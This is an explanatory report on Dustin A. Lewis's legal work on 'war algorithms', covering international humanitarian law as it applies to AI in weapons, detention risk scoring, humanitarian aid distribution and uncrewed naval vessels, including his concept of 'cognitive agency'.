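# Dustin A. Lewis's case for looking beyond autonomous weapons in the law of AI and war

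## What is a war algorithm, and why did Lewis look beyond autonomous weapons?

Dustin A. Lewis is the research director of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC). Since 2016 he has argued that lawyers concerned with artificial intelligence in war should look at algorithms in any function of war, not only at weapons. He first made the case with two Harvard colleagues, Gabriella Blum, a professor of human rights and humanitarian law, and Naz Modirzadeh, PILAC's founding director. Their paper, *War-Algorithm Accountability* (Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh, 2016), introduced the term "war algorithm" for what they wanted lawyers to examine.

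The relevant law is mainly international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. It governs conduct once fighting has begun, regardless of which side was right to go to war. Its best-known rules concern attacks. Parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. They may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate, and they must take precautions to spare civilians. IHL also bans a few weapons outright, including poisoned and chemical ones. But many of its rules don't concern weapons, such as those on whom a party may detain, how it must treat captives and how relief reaches people in need. Software can help a party keep or break any of these rules, which is the simplest reason to think a study of weapons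 will leave something out.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks up to 2016

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, though states have not agreed on a single definition. Some weapons that fit this description are old. Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College, gave the example of the Phalanx, which defends American naval ships against incoming missiles, in Inverse's *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, a magazine article about the Harvard project. The Phalanx switches on by itself when it detects a missile and could engage four or five in half a second, without an operator looking at each target.

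In *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later explained that such weapons differ from others because they trigger an attack in response to their surroundings, on the basis of a general target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. This creates a difficulty under IHL, because combatants have to judge the particular circumstances of an attack.

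Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. States can add protocols to the CCW on particular kinds of weapon, and by 2016 they had added five. The talks began as a push for another protocol, banning fully autonomous weapons. In April 2016, an informal meeting of experts recommended that the treaty's review conference that December consider setting up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. An earlier such group had led to a protocol against permanently blinding lasers. The conference did set up the new group, but the Harvard lawyers were writing before it decided. When they wrote, about two dozen states had endorsed "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without settling what the phrase required.

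Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, early advocates of a ban on fully autonomous weapons, published a report in 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, and in July 2015 thousands of AI researchers and other scientists signed an open letter against a military AI arms race. The campaigners argued that fully autonomous weapons could never comply with IHL, would dehumanize war by leaving lethal decisions to machines, and would make wars easier to wage.

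Others preferred to regulate autonomous weapons, mostly through existing law. They pointed out that IHL's general rules on attacks apply to any weapon. They thought states were unlikely to agree on a preemptive ban, and they worried that a ban would block beneficial uses of the technology. Governments also had reasons to keep pursuing these weapons. In March 2016, the Dutch foreign and defense ministries stated that autonomous weapons would have a role if the country's forces were to stay technologically advanced.

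### The argument of 2016

Lewis told Inverse that the program is not an advocacy organization and supports neither a ban nor any particular form of regulation. He and his two colleagues thought people were arguing over whether to ban or regulate something without agreeing on what it was.

Lawyers can usually assess military equipment without knowing how it works inside. Most IHL specialists could not give the technical specifications of a combat vehicle, and they rarely need to, because they start by identifying the relevant rule and beginning to apply it to the circumstances. But they do need to know what kind of thing they are assessing, and the PILAC briefing explains that they did not know this about autonomous weapons. Some people meant an automated component of an existing weapon, while others meant a platform that could sense, learn and launch attacks of its own. The subject was discussed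 under headings ranging from "lethal autonomous robots" to "intelligent partnerships", and the proposed standards also differed: meaningful human control, meaningful state control, and appropriate levels of human judgment. The three lawyers concluded that without a threshold classification, "a general legal analysis cannot proceed."

That conclusion is too strong if it covers every kind of analysis, because a lawyer can stipulate a definition and reason from it. The ICRC, for instance, used a working definition to conclude that an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if it operated unsupervised, unpredictably and without limits in time and space. The complaint is much more convincing as an explanation of why the Geneva talks had stalled, because the parties to a treaty have to agree on what its terms mean.

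A better definition would still have left the talks confined to weapons, because the CCW is a weapons treaty. States did not agree on whether the discussion should also cover systems that transport and guard detainees, provide medical care or help deliver humanitarian aid. The CCW was the only existing regime of its type open to additional kinds of weapon, so the debate largely stayed within its scope.

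Those limits don't match the technology. Much of it comes from commercial or academic work and has both civilian and military uses. It is also modular, so developers can move a component from one system to another. Lewis's example, in Inverse, was that the same underlying technology could help select and attack a target, provide medical supplies, or deal with an enemy captive. The PILAC briefing adds that a focus on weapons alone "might thwart attempts at regulation", but does not explain how. Presumably, a rule that applies only to the finished weapon would miss a component that developers could build for a harmless product and adapt later.

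Lewis also argued that other functions of war deserve regulation in their own right. He gave examples in *War algorithms and international law*, an October 2016 interview for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals. Armed forces might let algorithms do some of the work of guarding and transporting prisoners, or of controlling crowds in occupied territory. Aid agencies might use them for remote surgery, or to allocate food, clean water and shelter. He called the existing focus on weapons "understandable", given how lethal they are.

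Better evidence that the point was practical came from the Pentagon's own advisers. The Defense Science Board had just named five hard but attainable goals for military autonomy:

- generating strategic options from masses of data, social media included;
- swarms of cheap cooperating machines;
- detecting intrusions across networks of commercial devices;
- vehicles that withstand cyberattack;
- continuous planning of air operations.

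Only the swarm looks like a weapon in itself. The board was setting goals, though, so its list is weak evidence of what armies were using in 2016.

Lewis also thought the wider frame could help the narrower debate about autonomous weapons. Looking first at the technical ingredients might show people what law can regulate, which could help them decide what it should regulate. He presented this to PHAP as an assumption behind the briefing, and nobody had tested it.

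### The definition, tried on three systems

Lewis and colleagues define a war algorithm as an algorithm expressed in computer code, effectuated through a constructed system and capable of operating in relation to armed conflict. "War algorithm" is not an established term in law or engineering. A "constructed system" is the built thing through which the code takes effect, and the term is broad enough that the three lawyers can avoid arguing over what counts as a robot. Lewis explained to Inverse that the algorithm need only be able to operate in armed conflict, even if nobody designed it for that.

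The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar emitter and then destroys it. Its targeting software fits the definition of a war algorithm because it is code, it operates through a constructed system (the aircraft), and its purpose is war. The software fits whether or not the Harpy is labelled autonomous. The Harpy also shows why the older vocabulary caused trouble. Inverse describes it as "semi-autonomous", while the ICRC counts some loitering weapons, the class to which the Harpy belongs, among existing weapons that already have limited autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

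Suppose an army gives each detainee a risk score, using software that a court system first bought to help judges decide on bail. The software's civilian origin makes no difference, since the program can operate in a war. It is harder to say whether an office computer is a constructed system. The briefing's examples are turrets, missile systems and vehicles, "among many others". Lewis described the term more broadly to Inverse, as a manufactured platform that can gather information and help make a choice that is at least partly derived by algorithm. The risk score qualifies under that description.

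A supply scheduler also counts as a war algorithm. The US military used one in the Gulf War of 1990–91, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). It began as a testbed for new planning technology at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Developers worked intensively on it in the autumn of 1990, during the American build-up in the Gulf, to meet needs that the US Transportation Command had identified (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*). Planners there and at the US European Command used it that winter.

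A large deployment depends on a database of everything that has to move. With the older systems, creating or changing that database often took longer than the crisis lasted. DART let planners view the data graphically, ask "What if?", run a transport simulation, correct errors and try again. Berliner and colleagues reported that this cycle, which had often taken days, now took minutes, but they developed the system and so were not neutral judges of it. Although DART never aimed at anybody, it was a war algorithm because it was code that ran on workstations and operated in relation to an armed conflict.

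Only the Harpy, of the three systems, is a weapon. This matters legally because states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The ICRC interprets this duty of legal review to include software that supports decisions about using a weapon. A program that helps choose targets may therefore need review, while a detention score or a supply scheduler seemingly would not.

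The definition is in tension with another passage in the same briefing, where Lewis and colleagues describe their "foundational technological concern" more narrowly, as a built system's ability to help make an algorithm's "decision" and put it into effect "without further human intervention". The Harpy has that ability. The detention score does not if an officer reads it, makes up their own mind and signs the order, and DART did not either, since the planner chose among the alternatives. Both are decision-support systems, which give people assessments or recommendations to use in making their own decisions. The score could be said to "help" make a decision, but the officer who completes the decision has intervened further, so the phrase "without further human intervention" still seems to exclude it. The three lawyers drop that phrase a line later, where they reduce the concern to two elements,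 code and a suitably capable constructed system.

The definition is perhaps best read as marking out the whole field, and the core concern as marking the part where they expected the worst legal difficulties. Those difficulties come mostly from algorithms that learn. If a system's behavior depends on its training, and even its developers cannot fully predict or explain that behavior, it becomes harder to say whose act it was, who controlled it, what anyone could have foreseen, and what happened. The PILAC briefing calls these problems attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability.

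It also names judgments written into IHL that algorithms may or may not prove able to make, such as whether there is enough doubt about a person's status that an attacker must presume the person to be a civilian, and whether the necessities of war "imperatively" demand the destruction of civilian property. The PILAC briefing acknowledges that people first raised these worries about autonomous weapons. Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) note in *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, a summary for the national-security site Lawfare, that the briefing profiles more than three dozen weapons, weapon systems and platforms. Much of the briefing's legal discussion also follows the weapons debate, because states and scholars had done their work there. Its scope included detention and logistics, but it did not yet discuss either in much detail.

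### Who answers for a war algorithm

The three lawyers use "accountability" to mean that whoever exercises power over the design, development or use of a war algorithm must answer for that power. This could be a state or its army, a programmer, a legal adviser, an industry body or a member of an armed group. The lawyers adapted their three-part scheme from the International Law Association's work on holding international organizations to account.

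State responsibility is the body of rules on when a breach of international law is attributable to a state and what the state then owes. To establish a state's responsibility, a lawyer works out what the relevant rule requires, identifies a breach, attributes it to the state, considers any excuse and determines the remedy, which may include reparations. Individual criminal responsibility applies to people who commit international crimes such as war crimes. A court must decide whether the accused committed the crime, weigh any justification or excuse and, if it convicts, pass sentence.

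The PILAC briefing also describes "scrutiny governance", a looser category that does not depend on anyone having broken the law. It includes independent monitoring, non-binding resolutions, codes of conduct, self-regulation by technologists, and building legal norms into the technology, for example by making algorithms as easy as possible to audit. The category suits less dramatic systems, such as a scheduler that sends medical supplies to the wrong port. That error may breach no rule of IHL, but someone should still be able to find out why it happened.

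The three lawyers found that IHL and international criminal law already address many of the concerns people had raised about autonomous weapons, though perhaps not all. Their doubts were largely about practice. The PILAC briefing calls both state responsibility and criminal conviction "unfortunately relatively rare", and notes that in 2015 the parties to the Geneva Conventions could not muster the political support for a new forum on compliance with IHL. This is a weakness of IHL generally, and would be just as serious if armies did not use computers.

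The other doubt does concern algorithms. International criminal law rests on a principle from the Nuremberg judgment, that men, not "abstract entities", commit crimes against international law. A court therefore needs a person whose conduct and state of mind it can judge. When many people and a learning system share control, the court may find no such person, or may identify the wrong one. The briefing cites the researcher M. C. Elish, whose term "moral crumple zone" describes the human who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. The problem is not wholly new, since armies have long used distributed systems, and the three lawyers say only that learning systems "might" make it worse.

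They concluded that the two formal routes did not seem sufficient, even together, "at least not until we better understand what is at issue", and that people seeking accountability might also turn to softer methods. They were wary of those too, because some existing initiatives were less well informed than others and many had ideological or commercial motives. With so little formal regulation, even a poor initiative could have considerable influence. A code of conduct also binds only those who choose to follow it, a serious limitation when armies prefer to keep their methods secret.

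### The thesis of the 2020 essay

In *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, a short 2020 essay for the international-law blog Opinio Juris, Lewis returned to the functions that the briefing had mostly just listed. He kept the 2016 definition, which let him put aside the question of what counts as AI. He started from the ICRC's 2019 "Challenges" report, which treats autonomous weapons as the "immediate concern" in the use of AI to control military hardware. But the ICRC also suggests that AI in decision-making may have the most far-reaching implications. Those decisions could include whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, overall military strategy, and even the use of nuclear weapons.

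Lewis built on that passage and proposed a still broader view. He thought detention, humanitarian services, uncrewed maritime systems and legal advice had received "too little systematic attention", primarily from governments but also from civil society, technologists, scholars and the ICRC itself. He acknowledged some important early analyses. Of the four areas, only detention appears in the ICRC sentence he quotes.

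At least one of the four still involves weapons, since an uncrewed vessel may carry warheads and software to find targets for them. But the emphasis had shifted since 2016. In detention and legal advice, the systems are likely to inform a human decision, so the condition "without further human intervention" would exclude much of what now interested Lewis.

Lewis wrote that it "remains critical to place sufficient focus on weapons" and on the conduct of hostilities more widely. He argued that the other areas had received too little attention, but he did not rank them against weapons by the harm they might do.

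## What happens when AI helps decide whom to detain and who receives aid?

In a war between states, a party may generally hold captured enemy soldiers until active hostilities end, because they are soldiers. It does not have to estimate how dangerous each of them is, so predictive software would add little. But a state may detain civilians for security reasons without a criminal charge (internment) only as an exception, and the decision depends on the threat a particular person poses. Software that estimates that threat could therefore affect who is detained.

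### The law on interning civilians

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wars between states, sets two tests for interning a protected person (roughly, a civilian in the hands of a foreign state). A state may do so in its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and in occupied territory only for "imperative reasons of security". Mikhail Orkin, an ICRC legal adviser, explains in *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention* (2024) that both tests are met only if the person poses a threat and milder measures, such as reporting regularly to the police, would not be enough. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a state needs "serious and legitimate reasons" to think the person may seriously harm its security, for instance through sabotage or espionage.

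The Convention does not expressly require a state to decide each case individually from the start. Its drafters rejected a proposal for that requirement because a state might urgently need to detain very many people at once. But the Yugoslavia tribunal, several military manuals and the ICRC have interpreted the Convention as requiring case-by-case decisions. Under that interpretation, a state that detains many people at once must eventually justify the internment of each person.

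A court or other competent body must then promptly reconsider the decision, and review it again at least twice a year. The state must release the person as soon as the reasons for internment no longer exist. These rules apply only to wars between states and to occupation. Orkin notes that the IHL treaties provide neither grounds nor procedures for internment in conflicts with armed groups.

### Risk scores borrowed from bail and parole

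Some American courts use algorithmic risk scores to help decide bail, sentences and parole. In his 2020 essay, Lewis considered what might happen if armies adopted similar tools. These tools are attractive because statistics might make predictions more accurate and decisions more consistent. But the scores were already controversial in peacetime because people questioned the quality of the data and whether anyone could understand or review the results. Lewis expected several of these problems to get worse in war, when data is harder to collect systematically.

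He also worried about the use of proxies. Software cannot measure whether internment is "absolutely necessary", so it has to use things it can measure, such as a person's contacts or movements. Somebody must judge whether these are adequate substitutes for the legal test, and that judgment involves values as well as facts. Lewis thought that in conflicts with armed groups, where international law gives less guidance, armies might rely on doubtful examples from domestic criminal law. He left open whether algorithms would on the whole help or impede compliance with the law on detention, or perhaps transform it.

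The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in *Detaining by algorithm* (2019), had already explained why a bail score might not work for military detention. She used the term "portability trap", which the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors coined for the mistake of moving an algorithm into a setting it does not suit. An American bail score relies partly on past convictions, which prosecutors had to prove, and on arrests, which required probable cause. An army would have to train its software on data about people it had labelled as threats or non-threats, and nobody is likely to have tested those labels as rigorously.

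Tess Bridgeman, another lawyer, asked in 2019 whether an army could build a usable model. A model's predictions are reliable only if the people it assesses resemble those in its training data, and in a war alliances and signs of danger can change quickly. The army would also need to know whether it had been right about the people it had already detained, but it cannot observe what they would have done if free. Bridgeman thought error rates would probably be high, and that deferring too much to such a model could be inconsistent with IHL.

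Deeks also reported an objection of principle, that using a score means judging people by what others with similar characteristics have done. She replied that a score might be more accurate than a human's prediction, and might support release. She added that officers would presumably use it as guidance, which would leave room for other considerations, such as a detainee's remorse. Her third reply was that judges also draw on their experience of earlier defendants, even when they say they consider only the person in front of them. These are good reasons to allow a score as evidence, but they don't show that it could justify internment by itself. Deeks also warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

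### How an accurate tool could still be wrong about most people it flags

Suppose an occupying army uses an AI tool to score all 10,000 residents of a town, 100 of whom are real threats. The tool identifies 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. These figures are invented for this report as an illustration.

| | Real threats | Other residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
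| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged residents, about 8%, are threats. The tool classifies 90% of the people in each group correctly, but there are so many more harmless residents that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. If the army interned everyone flagged, it would detain 11 harmless people for each real threat.

A flag raises the chance that a resident is a threat from 1% to about 8%, which may be a reason to look more closely at that resident. The Convention sets no percentage, but it is hard to see how an 8% chance could be an imperative reason to intern a particular person. For even half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

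The result depends heavily on whom the army scores. Suppose it used the same tool only on 1,000 people already detained on other evidence, 300 of whom were real threats. The tool would flag 340 people and be right about 270 of them, or 79%. This is closer to bail and parole, which also concern people already in custody. But the other 70 people flagged would be harmless, and the score would not help the army decide whether a milder measure would be enough. Scores may be more useful for supporting release, because only 10 of the 8,920 residents without a flag in the town are threats. These calculations assume that the army knows its tool's error rates, which is doubtful if Bridgeman is right about wartime data.

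### What armies have used so far

There is little public evidence that armies use such scores. In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, surveyed AI in military detention and found hardly any public record of its use apart from biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints, irises and faces. In Afghanistan, coalition forces collected biometric data on almost nine million people and checked detainees against watchlists, which helped commanders decide whom to hold or release. An American program in Iraq enrolled about two million people. In the occupied Palestinian territories, Israel has used software that recognizes faces to decide who may pass and to pick out people it wants to arrest.

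Biometric matching identifies a person, whereas a risk score estimates what that person might do. Pejic knew of no publicly confirmed case in which an algorithm had fully determined a detention decision. *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (Lewis and Sweeney 2025) cites press reports that Israel used algorithms to search social media for signs of prospective attackers and used the results in detention decisions. It describes accounts of American and Chinese work on detention algorithms as speculation.

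The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because armies keep their methods secret and the software can be hard to understand even for people with access to it. Lewis and Sweeney call this combination a "double black box".

### The Red Cross analysis of November 2025

Two ICRC officials, Terry Hackett and Alexis Comninos, describe how a similar combination of opacity and secrecy affects internees. The detaining authority may not understand why its software made a recommendation, and may withhold some of what it does know for military reasons. An internee who doesn't know the reasons for their internment can hardly challenge it. Hackett and Comninos conclude in *Outsourcing humanity* (2025) that a system is unlikely to comply with IHL if it cannot give internees meaningful information about those reasons. Secrecy would hamper internees even without software. But a review board can normally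 ask an officer the reason for a decision, and an officer who relied on an opaque score may not know it.

The two officials accept that software may make recommendations, as long as humans make the legal determinations. They describe a legal version of the portability trap as well as the statistical one. For instance, a state might want to use software designed for a high-security prison to manage movement inside a prisoner-of-war camp with fewer guards. But prisoners of war are not held as punishment. The Third Geneva Convention gives them extensive freedom of movement within the camp, so using the software there could be unlawful even if it worked as intended in the prison.

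According to Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC's new commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention recognizes that surveillance cameras may discourage guards from abusing internees. But the commentary also requires that any use of biometric data be proportionate to a legitimate purpose, and that the data be secured according to its sensitivity.

Hackett and Comninos recommend that states test detention software in exercises and then "shadow test" it by running it alongside real operations without letting it influence any decision. Experts would compare its outputs with what happened afterwards. This precaution is sensible and would at least reveal tools that give absurd results. It would be less informative about the people the army interned, since nobody would learn whether they had really been dangerous.

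They also call for legal reviews before a state first uses a tool and whenever it changes the tool's purpose, setting or legal framework. They base this on the general duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions, rather than on the duty to review new weapons. They reason that a state cannot ensure respect if it has not checked what its software does. The general duty does not mention reviews, so a reluctant state could dispute this interpretation, but it would still have to explain how else it would keep its detentions lawful.

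### Cognitive agency

Lewis gave his own answer to what humans must do in the January 2025 paper, written with Hannah Sweeney, a graduate researcher at PILAC. A few years earlier, he had written that the people acting for a state arguably need to understand how a tool will perform in the circumstances, and to assess both before and after its use whether that use is lawful. In the new paper, he and Sweeney asked what the law assumes about those people's thinking.

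Lewis and Sweeney propose two premises, each qualified with "arguably". The first is that only humans can administer the performance of a state's obligations under IHL. The second is that they must exercise what the paper calls cognitive agency when they do so. Fulfilling an obligation requires certain cognitive tasks, such as assessments and judgments. A person with authority to act for the state exercises cognitive agency by knowing what the obligation is, intending in good faith to fulfil it, and making sure that each task is done to a sufficient standard.

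The argument for the first premise begins with the point that a state has no body or mind, so it can act only through people. When states developed this part of international law, nothing else could have acted for them. The rules on state responsibility rest on the same assumption, because they attribute people's conduct to the state. If nobody could trace a machine's output to a person acting for the state, a breach might occur for which no state was responsible.

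Lewis and Sweeney consider the objection that machines may come to perform some of these tasks better than people. They reply that performing a task is different from administering the obligation it belongs to. They found no state that had expressly stated that a machine could administer such an obligation, though they accept that this does not prove states agree with their premise.

The historical part of the argument is fairly weak, because only people being able to act for states in 1949 does not show that the law still requires it. The part about responsibility is stronger but may not require much. A lawyer could often attribute a machine's output to the state through the officer who chose to use it, even if that officer never looked at the results. The argument's practical effect must therefore come mostly from the second premise, and what that premise requires depends on the obligation.

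For the internment of a civilian in a state's own territory, Lewis and Sweeney list these tasks:

- defining what counts as a threat to the state's security;
- determining who is a protected person;
- gathering security information about protected persons in the area;
- determining whether a person belongs to a group that aims to cause disturbances;
- determining whether the person is engaging in espionage or sabotage;
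- determining whether the person otherwise seriously endangers security;
- deciding whether security makes it absolutely necessary to intern that person;
- reconsidering the decision at least twice a year.

A risk score covers little of this list. It might help with gathering information or with the three questions about what a person is doing. But somebody has to define a threat before the software can detect one, and deciding on necessity involves a value judgment as well as a prediction. Lewis and Sweeney treat such value judgments as part of cognitive agency, but acknowledge that one could classify them separately as moral agency.

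Merely "rubber stamping" an output would arguably fail the second premise, they write, because the person's mind would not be adequately engaged with the obligation. A clear case would be an officer in the invented town who signed 1,080 internment orders because the tool had produced 1,080 flags. Automation bias creates harder cases, in which an officer may know the law, act in good faith and read every file, yet trust the score far too much. Whether that officer has exercised cognitive agency seems to depend on whether the work met a "sufficient standard", and the paper does not say what standard is sufficient for internment.

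Lewis and Sweeney concede that cognitive agency is not an established legal term, and that legal doctrine does not expressly recognize it as a condition for performing IHL obligations. They present it as a new description of what the law already assumes. The framework also does not settle how much reliance on AI is lawful. States might reserve every task for humans or allow extensive reliance, and one might even be able to argue that officials ought to use AI in some situations, for example to get better information about where civilians are.

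The paper's main request is that states make public their position on each obligation. Lewis and Modirzadeh drew on it the following month at a workshop in New York for more than 90 diplomats, according to Harvard Law School.

### Deciding who receives aid

Mistakes in humanitarian work can deprive people of food, shelter or medicine. In 2020, Lewis described the hope that AI would help forecast where people will need aid, identify those in greatest need and deliver help faster. AI might also guard against adverse distinction, the discrimination IHL forbids in deciding who receives relief.

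Lewis doubted some of the assumptions behind this hope. Representative data are hard to collect even in peacetime, and collecting them in wartime may be infeasible. Many developers work in places like Silicon Valley, far from the people their tools affect, and the tools may threaten those people's rights, including privacy. Lewis called for considerable caution but did not think ruling out the technology was justified.

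Since then, aid agencies have increasingly used AI to assess needs, forecast displacement and plan relief. The Danish Refugee Council, for example, has tested a model that reportedly predicts the number of displaced people one to three years ahead. In *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (2026), Lewis and Taha Wiheba, a program fellow at PILAC, consider how states should use AI for humanitarian activities that IHL regulates. They found relatively few public examples of states relying on it extensively, so the paper is mostly advice to governments about proposals that may come.

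Lewis applies cognitive agency to relief through five considerations. In one hypothetical example, a war has displaced large numbers of civilians. Some people are reportedly collecting aid twice, while others may be getting none. State officials propose using an application to scan each recipient's face at the distribution site and compare it with a database of people registered for relief. The application would report a match, a non-match or an uncertain result, and an official would review it.

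The officials should first identify the relevant obligations and the humanitarian purpose. Here the state must provide relief without adverse distinction, and the purpose is to reach civilians in need. Preventing fraud may serve that purpose, but a system could eliminate duplicate rations and still leave hungry people without food.

The second consideration is which cognitive tasks those obligations require. Officials have to identify people in need, determine who is eligible, judge whether excluding someone would be adverse distinction, and decide whether there are enough safeguards. Facial recognition can establish that a face resembles one in the database, but it performs none of these tasks, and a match is useful only if the database already contains the right people. A family that fled before anyone could register it may be in greater need than the people in the database.

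Third, the officials need to work out what role the AI would play in practice. A non-match might prompt an official to ask more questions, or it might mean that someone gets nothing. The written procedure may not show which would happen. If a long line is waiting and the official has no other way to check identities, the official's review could easily become a formality.

The fourth consideration is whether the AI would support or undermine the humanitarian purpose. Lewis and Wiheba accept that the application might reduce duplication and speed up distribution. But it might also fail more often for some groups than for others, which could exclude people unequally even if no official meant to discriminate. The scans could also expose recipients to surveillance, targeting or detention. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they gained control of American-built biometric databases,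 and the Lieber Institute article recounts reports that fighters used them to identify, detain or execute former security personnel and opponents. A database of aid recipients could be seized and misused in the same way.

Finally, the officials should ask whether a legally responsible human could still exercise sufficient cognitive agency. The person at the site would need to understand the application's limits, recognize when a non-match should not lead to exclusion, and take responsibility for the decision. This would be especially hard if officials could not meaningfully review or contest a result.

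A careful official might ask much of this about any new system. Starting from a particular legal obligation and the thinking it requires is more distinctive, and it makes it harder to treat accurate face matching as proof that aid is reaching the right people. The five considerations leave open whether a state should adopt the application, and Lewis and Wiheba say their examples are not meant to predetermine an outcome. A state could, for instance, give food to anyone the application fails to recognize and investigate afterwards. Some people would then collect twice, but nobody would be denied food because the application failed to recognize them.

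## What legal problems do uncrewed naval vessels and automated legal advice raise?

In detention and relief, lawyers mostly know which rules apply and argue about whether software can help people follow them. At sea, they also disagree about how to classify uncrewed craft, so they cannot be sure which rules govern them. In his 2020 essay, Lewis asked whether uncrewed maritime systems, meaning military craft with no people aboard, are warships, torpedoes, naval mines or something else. He was most concerned about craft that can recognize and attack a target automatically. The law professors Nasu and Letts (2020) had examined the same three labels in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* without endorsing any.

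### One boat, three labels

Suppose a navy sends out an uncrewed, eight-meter boat with explosives in its bow. Software steers it and can recognize enemy ships, and an officer ashore can take over or call off an attack. If the boat finds no target, it returns.

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship is a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries the state's marks. It must be under the command of a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline." A navy can paint those marks on an uncrewed vessel, and scholars generally agree that a craft can be a ship without people aboard. An officer ashore may well count as the commander, since the Convention does not specify where a commander has to be, but the crew requirement is harder to meet.

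Nasu and Letts thought a plain reading of the definition of a warship excludes craft like this one. But they traced the definition to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, whose drafters had no reason to think about uncrewed vessels. In 1856, states had abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack an enemy, and they wanted any ship that fought to be under state control. A serving sailor who operates the boat from shore is under that control too. This is a good argument for calling the boat a warship, though it is weaker if software, rather than the sailor, runs the whole mission.

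The law does not require a torpedo to have a crew. But another 1907 treaty, Hague Convention VIII, requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed, which in practice often means sinking. Nasu and Letts suggested that the label "torpedo" would suit a single-use craft better than one its navy could recover. The boat in the example falls between the two, because it destroys itself only if it finds a target. It would also be hard to say when the boat had missed, because it could turn around and try again, whereas an ordinary torpedo eventually runs out of power.

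An uncrewed boat with built-in explosives functions as a mine if it stops its engine and waits in a shipping lane. Hague VIII prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. States have since extended its basic principles to newer mines, so the law now mainly regulates how navies use them. Navies must direct mines at military objectives, take precautions to protect merchant shipping, and give notice of danger zones. Lewis was unsure whether these rules extend to a vessel that becomes a weapon because of the explosives built into it. Mines and torpedoes had begun to merge before AI became a concern. The US Navy once deployed a mine that fired a torpedo when it detected a submarine, and has another that travels to its position and waits there.

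### What depends on the label

Whether an uncrewed boat counts as a ship or a weapon matters even in peacetime. Ships have a right of innocent passage through a foreign state's territorial sea, provided they keep moving and do not threaten that state's peace, good order or security. Weapons have no such right, so if the boat counts as a torpedo or a mine, its presence there without consent violates the coastal state's sovereignty, and that state may decide to seize or destroy it.

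Even if an uncrewed boat were classed as a warship, coastal states might still not let it pass. Some states already want foreign warships to give notice or request permission before passing, and a coastal state might regard any craft that can attack on its own as a threat. Nasu and Letts warned that if a state unilaterally broadened the definition of a warship, more coastal states might start to challenge the passage of ordinary warships.

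Some disputes over uncrewed vessels do not depend on the vessel's legal category. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone while a US government ship was recovering it in the South China Sea. Nasu and Letts concluded that China had no right to take the drone, whatever its legal category, because it was US government property.

A large group of these boats would raise the more serious question of whether their presence was an unlawful use of force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua through acts that included laying mines in its waters. Lewis inferred that enough naval mines, placed without the coastal state's consent, could amount to an unlawful use of force. Neither he nor Nasu and Letts suggested how many would be enough. If the boats were warships rather than mines, waiting off a foreign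 coast would still not be innocent passage, because passage has to be continuous. But the coastal state would have to base a claim of unlawful force on what the boats were doing or threatening to do, not simply on the law about mines.

During a war between states, only warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade. A weapon doesn't need these rights, because the state using it has them. A navy would therefore be worst off if its uncrewed vessel were classified as a ship but not a warship. According to Nasu and Letts, such a vessel could attack lawfully only in self-defense, or if a warship launched it and kept sufficient control over it. Even an uncrewed vessel with warship status would be poorly suited to searching merchant ships, because someone has to board them and inspect the cargo.

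Lewis wrote that it "may be important" to settle these labels, "perhaps especially" before a war involving such craft, because states might have consequential disagreements. Timing would matter because a government in peacetime does not know whether it will be sending these boats or trying to keep them out, so it has some reason to accept a rule that is fair to both sides. Once a war has started, it will prefer the label that helps it. The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* describes how such a dispute might unfold in Asia. A state with uncrewed craft insists that they are lawful warships, and a rival without them alleges violations of the law of naval warfare and begins reprisals.

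### The wars came first

Sea drones, as the press usually calls these craft, became a regular part of war before states had agreed on how to label them. In October 2022, Ukrainian sea drones reportedly damaged a Russian frigate and a minesweeper at Sevastopol. *From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of sea drones, also lists a corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship that Ukraine reportedly sank in 2024 with Magura V5 drones. In 2025 the media reported that Maguras had shot down a helicopter and a fighter jet.

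Three Corsair sea drones hit Iran's naval base at Bandar Abbas on July 12, 2026, in the first known American use of such craft in combat, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that they blew up a drydock with a submarine in it.

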